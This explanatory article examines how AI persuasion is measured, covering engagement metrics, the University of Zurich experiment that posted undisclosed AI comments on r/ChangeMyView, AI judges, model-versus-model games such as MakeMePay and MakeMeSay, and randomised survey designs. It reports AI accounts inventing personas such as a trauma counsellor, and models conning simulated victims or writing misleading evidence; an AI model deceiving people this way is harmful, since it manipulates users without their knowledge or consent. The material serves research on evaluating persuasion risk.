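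Overall, the likes made no difference to participants' views, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. Only a third could say afterwards which side had received more likes. However, the opinions of people who spent at least an hour a day on Facebook or Twitter moved about 0.12 standard deviations towards the side with more likes, mostly among those who had noticed the like counts.

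That last result needs caution because it comes from one of several subgroups that the researchers examined, and people who notice likes may differ from other people in many ways. The researchers also prompted a separate group of Americans to pay attention to likes, which should have strengthened the effect, but the effect disappeared among the heavy users. Endorsement counts may well sway some readers, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

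If likes add to a post's influence, they matter for its real-world impact, as reach does. But even firm evidence of this effect would not make likes a measure of how persuasive an AI model's words are, because the same words would then persuade more people with 100 likes beneath them than with none.

### How strong would the link have to be?

Engagement could still be a useful proxy if it were closely enough correlated with persuasion. Suppose an evaluator compares two messages and picks the one with more engagement. If both quantities follow the usual bell curve and their correlation is r, the chance of picking the more persuasive message is:

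chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Chance of picking the more persuasive message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.4 between engagement and persuasion would be good enough for drawing up a shortlist. The top tenth of messages by engagement would be about 0.7 standard deviations more persuasive than average, and the evaluator could then test those in a randomised survey. But an evaluator who used engagement to decide which of two AI models is more persuasive would be wrong more than a third of the time. For that decision, a correlation near 0.9 seems a reasonable minimum. The figures of 0.34 and 0.41 from Costello and colleagues are far lower, and they compare people rather than messages.

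The correlation also has to hold among the messages the evaluator wants to compare. In a collection that runs from gibberish to brilliant speeches, engagement and persuasion will rise together because gibberish neither engages nor persuades. Messages from competent AI models vary much less. If the correlation is 0.7 in the full collection, and engagement varies only 40% as much among the models' messages, the correlation among those messages drops to about 0.37, even though the underlying relationship is the same. The correlation would also have to hold within each topic, and for opponents as well as supporters, or it might reflect only which subjects are popular.

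Even if engagement correlated perfectly with persuasion, it would only show which messages are more persuasive, not how much they change opinion. The most-liked of a thousand messages could also be the most persuasive and still move people by only a tenth of a point. An evaluator therefore couldn't tell from likes alone whether a model can "substantially" change beliefs, as Google's threshold requires. They would need randomised surveys of at least some messages to learn how many points opinion shifts for a given amount of engagement.

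The correlation between engagement and persuasion may no longer hold once a developer trains a model to win approval, since flattery and outrage can win approval without changing anyone's mind. The evaluator would then have to measure the correlation again on the new model's output, using the surveys that engagement metrics were meant to replace.

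## What did the Reddit experiment with undisclosed AI comments show?

Likes and votes don't show whether anyone changed their mind, but users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView report this directly. Someone posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, accepting that they may be wrong, and other users argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard.

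*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a poster who argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One reply asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how insurers would settle who was at fault. Another described a driver doing 35 miles an hour in the same lane as one who wants to do 65, and earned a delta. Unlike an upvote, the delta came from the person whose opinion was in question and credited a specific argument.

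This makes the delta about the best engagement signal for persuasion, and researchers have relied on it heavily since Tan and colleagues released more than 20,000 of the forum's discussions from 2013 to 2015. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used 7,254 comments from delta-winning exchanges as a benchmark for AI-written arguments. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, calls the delta an "explicit, user-generated signal of persuasion success". *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has models predict which replies will earn a delta. OpenAI has also tested its models on posts from the forum, without posting their responses there.

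### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts they ran to post comments in Reddit discussions without disclosing that AI had written them. They reported the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three AI conditions.

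| Source of the comment | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | The post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, and extra training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
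| Human users | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The accounts usually posted the winner about 15 minutes later. They commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

The researchers concluded that AI outperformed human persuaders by a factor of three to six. They also reported that the accounts gained over 10,000 points of karma, a reputation score based on other users' votes. That is roughly six or seven points for each of the 1,532 AI comments in the archive that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. Karma is the weaker evidence of persuasion because any reader can vote, including those who already agreed.

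The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and users objected that nobody had asked for their consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and that the lead researcher received a formal warning. The researchers then decided not to publish the paper, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

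### Was the comparison with people fair?

The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions but did not randomise between AI and people. Human users chose which posts to answer, when, and how hard to try.

Tan and colleagues found that in discussions on this forum with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The AI accounts usually commented early. The Zurich researchers say their results hold after they control for the time between post and comment, so speed probably doesn't fully explain them.

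Differences in effort are harder to adjust for. The human figure covers direct replies to posts, including ones written in a minute. The median AI comment was 226 words long, and Tan and colleagues found that longer replies win more often. The experiment's abstract places the personalised AI in the 99th percentile of users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, the political scientist Kevin Munger calls that ranking meaningless because few people will put as much work into a comment as a model does.

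Choosing the best of 16 drafts also complicates the comparison, because the 17% and 18% success rates reflect both the models and the selection procedure. Such selection is legitimate in a test of persuasion capability, but someone who asks a chatbot for one argument shouldn't expect the same success.

The AI also made up personal identities. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the archived comments and found that 43% claimed one, such as a profession or a past trauma. An invented experience may well persuade people, and an evaluator should count that as part of what the system can do, but it means that a higher delta rate isn't evidence of better arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed could not compare the three conditions, because the archive does not record which one produced each comment.

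A more basic problem would remain even if the AI and the human users had competed on equal terms. The experiment had no group of posts that the AI left alone. Tan and colleagues found that in busy discussions, about 30% of posters gave someone a delta. Suppose that 30 of 100 posters would have changed their minds anyway, because some user would sooner or later have made the decisive point. The AI gets there first and collects 17 deltas, all from those 30 people:

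delta rate for the AI = 17 ÷ 100 = 17%

extra posters who changed their minds = 30 − 30 = 0

This is an extreme case, and the AI probably did persuade some people whom no other commenter would have persuaded. But posters give deltas to the commenters they credit with changing their minds, so counting deltas doesn't measure the treatment effect. To estimate that effect, the researchers could have left a random third of the posts alone and counted how many posters in each group changed their minds for any reason.

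### The 583 missing posts

The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. Munger points out that the deletions happened after the AI had commented, so they may be related to how the discussion went. He argues that this "could explain the entirety of the effect".

Deletions could inflate the delta rate. The forum requires posters to respond promptly to challengers. If moderators removed posts because the poster never replied, they removed cases in which a delta was impossible. The researchers may also have discarded some posts themselves. Munger quotes their plan to delete any AI comment that they judged unethical or that mentioned its AI origin, and to discard the post along with it. Deletions could also lower the rate, for example if some posters deleted their posts after changing their minds.

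The abstract does not break down the deletions, but simple arithmetic limits the damage they could have done. If the three conditions were equal in size, each had about 159 of the 478 posts:

deltas ≈ 159 × (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090) ≈ 70

That is 14.6% of the posts that remained. Now put the missing posts back, assuming first that none of them would have produced a delta, and then that all of them would have:

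lowest possible rate = 70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

highest possible rate = (70 + 583) ÷ 1,061 ≈ 61.5%

The true rate for all 1,061 posts must lie within this very wide range. Even the lowest value is more than twice the human rate of 2.7%, so Munger's claim is too strong for the AI conditions taken together. In the worst case, the deletions account for about two thirds of the gap between AI and people. The community-aligned condition's advantage over people is more doubtful. If it lost the same share of posts as the others, its worst-case rate is about 4%, and with so few deltas the margin of error includes the human rate.

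This assumes that the 2.7% rate for human comments is complete. It may not be, because the abstract does not explain how the researchers treated human comments on deleted posts. Suppose they left out the same share of human comments as of AI comments. It seems unlikely that the gap would disappear, since the omitted human comments would need to have won deltas about 10% of the time, more than three times their usual rate, while the AI comments on deleted posts won none.

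The worst case may be too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7%. Since only about 70 of those deltas are in the analysis, some of the rest probably came from the dropped posts. Others may have come from discussions outside the 1,061, from follow-up comments, or from readers other than the poster, who can also award deltas. The 7.7% can't replace the 14.6%, because the two have different denominators.

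### What a delta leaves out

Even if the true delta rate was 15%, it would still be unclear how much anyone's opinion had moved. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes between posters who abandon their view, those who modify it, and those who only concede a good point. Posters in all three groups may award a delta, and the rate counts every delta equally.

Because a delta is all-or-nothing, it can also miss large changes. Imagine two people who post against the lower speed limit. One moves from 10 to 35 on the 100-point scale, still opposes the limit and awards no delta. The other moves from 45 to 50 and gives a delta for an interesting point about cyclists. The delta count includes only the second person, whose opinion moved a fifth as far. Freeborn and colleagues think deltas almost certainly understate smaller shifts, and treat their estimates of how often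 persuasion happens as conservative.

Politeness could inflate the count of deltas. Posters award them in public, to someone who has just put effort into answering them, on a forum that rewards open-mindedness. In one discussion in the Zurich abstract, the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. A challenger proposed paying all teachers more, and the poster called this a good argument, agreed and gave a delta. It isn't clear whether the poster had given up the original idea or had only accepted a second one alongside it.

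Freeborn and colleagues also found that replies were more likely to earn deltas if they conceded something or showed empathy, and less likely if they attacked the poster's assumptions. Gentle arguments may be more persuasive, or posters may award deltas in return for courtesy, and deltas alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that deltas are more than courtesy. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022) reports that awarding a delta is associated with a later change in which Reddit communities a person takes part in. That would be hard to explain if deltas were only polite, but it doesn't prove that posters' opinions changed when they said they did, because people whose interests were already shifting might both award more deltas and move to new communities. The Zurich researchers had no comparable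 follow-up. They did not ask posters to rate their opinions before the discussion, or contact them a week later to find out whether the new opinion had lasted.

The posters had also asked for counterarguments, which most people who encounter an AI model's arguments have not done. That may make a large difference. In an experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot covertly argued with its users for eight weeks and barely changed their opinions.

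### What the experiment does support

About 70 times, a poster publicly credited an undisclosed AI comment with changing their view. The posters weren't paid and didn't know they were in a study, so two common worries about laboratory experiments don't apply. Alpert and Adams (2025) suggest in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that a few of the posters may have been bots themselves, but it would be odd if most were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI comments can persuade some people who are open to argument, in a real forum where human users compete for the same deltas.

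The experiment is also some evidence that ordinary users struggle to spot AI comments. According to the abstract, nobody on the forum raised the possibility that AI had written them. Reddit, however, told Research Live that its own systems had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public.

The comparisons among the three AI conditions are more reliable than the comparison with people because the researchers assigned posts to those conditions at random. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a useful advantage or a modest disadvantage. The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the others, even though they came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. This may reflect the choice of model, since that condition used only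 a version of GPT-4o and the other two drew on three different models. Unequal deletions could also have distorted these comparisons, and the abstract doesn't report how many posts each condition lost.

The Zurich researchers may well have been right that AI persuades better than people do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found that it does in controlled experiments, even against professional canvassers and champion debaters.

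## Can readers, or other AI models, judge what is persuasive?

The easiest way to compare two arguments is to ask someone which is more persuasive. OpenAI (2024) reported doing this in the o1 system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model), and OpenAI (2025) repeated the test for o3-mini.

OpenAI's test used old posts from r/ChangeMyView, but the original posters took no part. OpenAI collected persuasive replies by human users and had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators read a post with one reply, from a person or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. They did not need to share the poster's view, and OpenAI did not report their own views on the issue. After 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

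That percentile is a probability:

percentile = chance that a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply

Suppose every human reply scores 3, while 85 of 100 model replies score 4 and the other 15 score 2. The model is at the 85th percentile. If those 85 replies had scored 5, the model would still be at the 85th percentile, although its average lead over the human replies would have more than doubled.

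The calculation also doesn't include anyone's opinion on the subject of the post. In one of OpenAI's examples, the poster thinks visitors should take their shoes off by default. An evaluator who already disagrees with the poster, or who has never considered the question, can give a clever reply a 5 without changing her mind.

OpenAI relied partly on these grades when it rated o3-mini's persuasion risk. It rated the model "Medium" because its writing was about as persuasive as people's but did not outperform the best human writers. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "High" after safety measures.

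In a second test, people saw two short political messages and chose the more persuasive one, as if reading them on social media. OpenAI reported that o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o in December 2024 and 53.3% in January 2025, which reversed the order of the two models. OpenAI had kept updating GPT-4o, so the reversal may reflect changes in that model, though different readers or chance could also explain it. Neither win rate shows whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

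### Ratings and results

Health campaigners face the same problem when they choose between anti-smoking posters. Many ask a sample of people how convincing each poster seems and hope that these ratings, called perceived persuasiveness, predict how much the poster will actually persuade people.

Some evidence supports the practice. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* examined two sets of data on messages that appeal to fear. Both fitted better with people judging a message effective before it persuaded them than with people judging it effective because it had already persuaded them.

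In *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), the communication researcher O'Keefe objects that correlations between individuals' persuasiveness ratings and their attitudes can't show which message works better. An invented example with two leaflets about the speed limit, each read by three people, shows why.

| | Ratings of the leaflet (1–7) | Average rating | Support for the limit afterwards (0–100) | Average support |
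|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 40, 50, 60 | 50 |
| Leaflet B | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 45, 55, 65 | 55 |

Across the six readers, ratings and support have a correlation of 0.66, because people who like a leaflet also tend to like the speed limit. But readers gave leaflet A higher ratings, even though those who read leaflet B ended up more supportive.

The relevant evidence therefore compares messages. *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe, 2018) gathered such comparisons and found that the higher-rated message was more persuasive only 58% of the time. By the earlier formula for picking the better of two messages, 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.41, if it held between messages, would give only 63%.

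Professional experience doesn't seem to help people much in judging which messages persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 campaign messages in large survey experiments and asked people who work in politics to predict those effects. The professionals did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public.

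One reason may be that there is often little difference to detect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) draws on 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The typical choice had an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. When true differences are this small, the worse message will sometimes win an experiment by chance, so the 58% probably understates how good the raters were. A campaign loses little by choosing the slightly worse poster, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a new AI model is more persuasive than the last one may be looking for a difference of this size.

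A better inexpensive way to test a leaflet about the speed limit is to ask people about the speed limit instead of the leaflet. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

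*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that people judge changes in their own opinions better than they judge a text's persuasiveness. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Commentators were appalled, but Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway, not that the allegations had increased their support.

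To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock compared such answers with the results of randomised experiments on the same information. Answers to the usual question, which asks whether something made people more or less supportive, were wrong about the direction of the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons.

*Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* reports an extreme case. About 87% of Democrats said that a disputed accusation made them less likely to vote for a candidate. But in the experiment, the accusation's estimated effect on Democrats was 0.02 points on the rating scale (95% interval −0.61 to 0.65). When the researchers first let people say how much they supported the candidate, the share who said "less likely" fell to 63%. Each of these groups had only about 50 people, but the fall is what we would expect if people were using the question to express their general opinion.

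Graham and Coppock instead recommend asking people for their opinion, then asking how they would have answered if they had not known the information. The difference between the two answers was in the wrong direction in only 3 of 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock don't claim that this removes the bias, since people still have to guess at an opinion they never held. They treat the result as a measure of how people believe their opinions changed.

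AI companies could easily make the Alabama pollster's mistake. If our resident says that a chatbot made her more supportive of the speed limit, she may only mean that she supports it.

### AI models as the audience

Human judges cost money, and researchers can't ethically let a model defraud people. Evaluators therefore often test one AI model on another. OpenAI used two games between models alongside its human ratings.

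In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone who has just received $100. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o as the victim. A version of o3-mini without the final safety training got a payment 79% of the time, but collected only 9% of the money, or about $11 per payment.

In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to use a secret codeword, such as "crate", without using the word first. It wins if the other model uses the word and afterwards cannot guess what the codeword was. The same version of o3-mini won 73% of its games against GPT-4o. Winning takes some skill at steering a conversation but doesn't require changing anyone's opinion.

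If such games measured a general ability to persuade, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) checked this by adapting nine published tests and running them on the same fifteen models. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener and GPT-4o the judge wherever a test needed one. The last column below shows how closely each test's ranking followed the models' general capability, which the researchers measured with one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following.

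| Test | The model's task | What the score records | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a social or political claim | Change in the listener's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | How often the judge prefers it to a text by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the listener's stated intention | 0.63 |
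| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Preference of a program trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | The judge's grade for the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener out of money | Dollars received | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the listener gives that answer | −0.57 |
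| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group of three models | How far the other two adopt it | Left out because scores were unreliable |

The tests do not even define success the same way. In Benign Request, the judge grades the attempt regardless of whether the listener accepts or refuses. Tactics that look effective may therefore score well, although Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success with people.

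### Seven different winners

The scores are in different units (dollars, games won, points on a scale), so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the models' rankings on each test. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Place on test 1 | Place on test 2 | Difference, squared |
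|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With n models, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

= 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.2

The real tests agreed about as poorly as this. Among the eight reliable tests, the mean rank correlation between pairs was 0.25, and the highest was only 0.73. Seven different models came first across all nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

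In the example, the tests' limited agreement comes from model D, which both rank last. They rank the other three models in opposite orders. The study's results were similar. Most tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, and the mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines. Among the five most advanced models, it was 0.00. Regulators and developers worry most about these five, and the choice of test may largely decide which of them looks most persuasive.

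Chance explains little of this. Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items in half, and the two halves of the eight reliable tests ranked the models similarly. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the mean correlation only to 0.29.

Refusals explain more, because the researchers gave a refusal zero points, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Leaving out refusals and empty answers raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

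Some models also decline the task without saying so. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused the False Claim test outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Scoring only the paragraphs that followed the test's instructions raised False Claim's mean correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to a moderate 0.38.

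The 91% may slightly overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because a model that chooses which false claims to support may choose the plausible ones. Still, the original score clearly mixes capability with propensity. A model can score low because it can't mislead people or because it won't, and one that won't may become dangerous if someone removes its safety training. Developers can separate capability from propensity by testing a model before that training, as OpenAI did with o3-mini, but outside researchers usually have only the released version.

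General capability accounts for some of the agreement that remains. Subjective Opinion's ranking of the models was closer to those of the capability benchmarks than to that of any other persuasion test. After the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability could predict, the mean correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15. This isn't a fault in itself, since a persuasive model presumably needs to be capable, but two tests may agree only because models that follow instructions well score higher on both.

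The kind of task seems to matter too. The five tests of mostly honest persuasion had a mean correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three reliable tests of manipulation had a mean correlation of only 0.03. This difference is tentative because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings tried.

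All of these results come from adapted versions of the tests, which used a single AI listener. Even if the tests had agreed perfectly, they could all have been wrong about what persuades people.

### How well do AI judges match people?

An AI judge can match human ratings fairly well. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts in the Rationale test with 211 human verdicts and found 77% agreement. But those people were also judging texts, and such ratings are a poor guide to which message changes minds.

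Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, compared an AI judge with survey answers. They had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o for three rounds on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. GPT-4o always argued against the participant's initial position. On a 100-point scale, participants' answers moved about 10 points towards the AI's side. (There was no control group.)

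GPT-5.5 then scored each of the 1,209 messages that participants had written for how far the writer agreed with the statement under debate. The shift in these scores between the first and last rounds correlated only modestly with the change in survey answers. A method that needs less computing power, which turns sentences into numbers and measures how close they are to each side's position, showed no significant correlation with the survey.

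By every text measure, participants in the transcripts also conceded more slowly on surveillance than on social media, but in the survey, their opinions on the two topics moved by about the same amount. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be more guarded about what they concede in a political argument, even as they update their views.

A judge that sees only the argument has less to go on than GPT-5.5 had when it could read what the participants wrote. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, in which only one reply had earned a delta, and asked eight models about each reply separately. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, at about 59%, which is close to O'Keefe's 58% for human ratings, though the tasks differ.

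Some of these errors may come from using deltas as the measure, because a reply can persuade someone who never awards one. But the models also responded to different features than the posters did. Posters gave more deltas to replies with new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied only on emotion were rare, but they persuaded 42% of posters and, on average, 24% of the models.

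The wording of the instructions also affected the judgements. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted an argument in 38% of all its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8%. When it played an outside observer, those figures were almost exactly reversed. So an evaluator could make the same arguments look strong or weak by changing the judge's role.

Adding more AI judges may not help much. The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong.

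### When a cheap judge is good enough

Even a weak judge is useful for choosing among drafts that cost almost nothing to write. The Zurich researchers' system wrote 16 drafts of each Reddit comment and had an AI judge pick one. Suppose the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.25 with them. The best of 16 random draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so:

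expected gain = 0.25 × 1.77 ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

If the drafts' effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale, the chosen draft will move readers by about 0.9 points more than a random one. That gain could be valuable to a campaign with a million readers. But it is relative to the other drafts, and the judge's choice doesn't show whether the chosen draft moves readers by 1 point or by 10.

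Cheap tests can also screen out models that go off topic or refuse the task, before a developer pays for human participants. For fraud, tests may only be acceptable with simulated victims. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tests that match the risk, and reporting refusals separately from failures. A developer shouldn't treat a low MakeMePay score as a reason to release a model, because a model that refuses to play gets the same score as one that plays and fails.

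## How does a randomised before-and-after survey measure opinion change?

A randomised before-and-after survey measures what people think about an issue by asking them directly, unlike votes, ratings and games between models. The largest experiments on AI persuasion use this method.

### The procedure

Suppose researchers want to know how far a chatbot can raise support for the lower speed limit.

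1. They recruit participants, usually through Prolific or a similar site.
2. Each participant rates her support for the limit from 0 to 100.
3. Software assigns her at random to the chatbot group or the control group.
4. People in the chatbot group discuss the limit with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for it. People in the control group do nothing, or chat about something else.
5. Everyone answers the original question again.
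6. The researchers compare the two groups' second answers, taking the first answers into account.

The first question comes before the random assignment so that nothing about the assignment can influence the answer.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants said how far they agreed with several statements about one of 707 political issues, then talked to one of 19 AI models. They could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average.

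### Why two answers are not enough

People's answers can change between the two questions even if the chatbot has no effect. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. A man who rates the speed limit at 20 may be a settled opponent, or he may usually say 30 and have spent that morning stuck behind a tractor. If the two answers are equally spread out, then on average:

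expected second answer = overall average + correlation × (first answer − overall average)

With an overall average of 50 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers, people who first said 20 will next say:

50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26

If researchers recruited only people who said 20, and had a chatbot argue for the limit, they would record a rise of 6 points even if the chatbot persuaded nobody.

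This matters most when the AI always argues against the participant's starting position. It may explain part of the 10-point shift that Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst found in debates with GPT-4o, since their study had no control group.

News, such as the accident on the high street in the earlier example, can also shift opinions between the two questions. The first question may itself affect the second answer, since someone who has never thought about speed limits may start thinking about them once asked, and answer differently ten minutes later.

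All of this happens in a randomly assigned control group too, so researchers can subtract it. If opponents' scores rise from 20 to 26 in the control group and from 20 to 31 in the chatbot group, the chatbot's effect is 11 minus 6, or 5 points.

### What the first answer adds

Since the control group does so much of the work, researchers could skip the first question and simply compare the groups afterwards. This gives the right result on average. But people differ far more in their opinions of a speed limit than a conversation is likely to change them, and those differences can hide a small effect. Knowing where each person started lets researchers remove much of that variation. They usually do it by fitting this equation to the data:

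second answer = a + b × first answer + effect × group + unexplained variation

Here "group" is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for the control group, b is the share of a difference in first answers that typically remains in the second answers, and "effect" is the estimated treatment effect.

Imagine that, by bad luck, the chatbot group starts out slightly less favourable to the limit.

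| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 48 | 55 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 |

Comparing only the second answers gives an effect of 3 points. Comparing the changes gives 7 − 2 = 5 points, but this assumes that the chatbot group's 2-point handicap would have lasted in full. If b is 0.8, only 1.6 points of it would have lasted, so the adjusted estimate is:

(55 − 52) − 0.8 × (48 − 50) = 4.6 points

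All three methods are right on average over many experiments, but they differ in variance, the square of the standard error, which measures how far a single experiment's estimate is likely to be off. If r is the correlation between the first and second answers, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the variance by 1 − r². Comparing changes multiplies it by 2 × (1 − r), again assuming the answers are equally spread out both times.

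| Correlation between answers | Variance if researchers ignore the first answer | Variance if they compare changes | Variance if they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

When people's first and second answers are only weakly correlated, comparing changes between them gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the first answer. In a large sample, adjusting for the first answer is at least as precise as either alternative, which is why most researchers prefer it.

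The gain in precision greatly reduces the number of people a study needs. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 30, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Without the first answer, they need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the first answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the second, they need only 36% as many:

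1,570 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 565 people per group

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting small differences between AI systems takes many participants. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving a model personal information about the participant made it only 0.43 points more persuasive (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). On the assumptions above, a simple two-group experiment would need about 27,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The researchers detected it by combining several methods of personalisation across their three experiments.

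### Does asking first change the effect?

Many researchers used to avoid the first question because they feared it would distort the result. A participant who has just rated the speed limit at 30 may stick to 30 to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies comparing different designs. Asking twice tended to produce the same effects as asking once, with much greater precision, and they encouraged other researchers to ask twice.

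A larger test found that asking for people's opinions beforehand causes a small distortion. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated six well-known experiments on three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total. In one experiment, they told some participants that foreign aid makes up only about 1% of the US federal budget. In the most representative sample, this raised support for foreign aid by 8.9 points out of 100 when they measured support only afterwards, and by 6.5 points when they also measured it beforehand. Across all 18 comparisons, asking beforehand shrank the effect by an average of 20% (95% interval 12% to 29%). It also roughly halved the standard error, so Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most purposes.

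Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and the standard error is 1.5 points without the first question. Asking first lowers the expected estimate to 2.4 points and the standard error to 0.75. The typical error, which combines the bias and the chance variation, is then:

√(0.6² + 0.75²) ≈ 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 points without the first question

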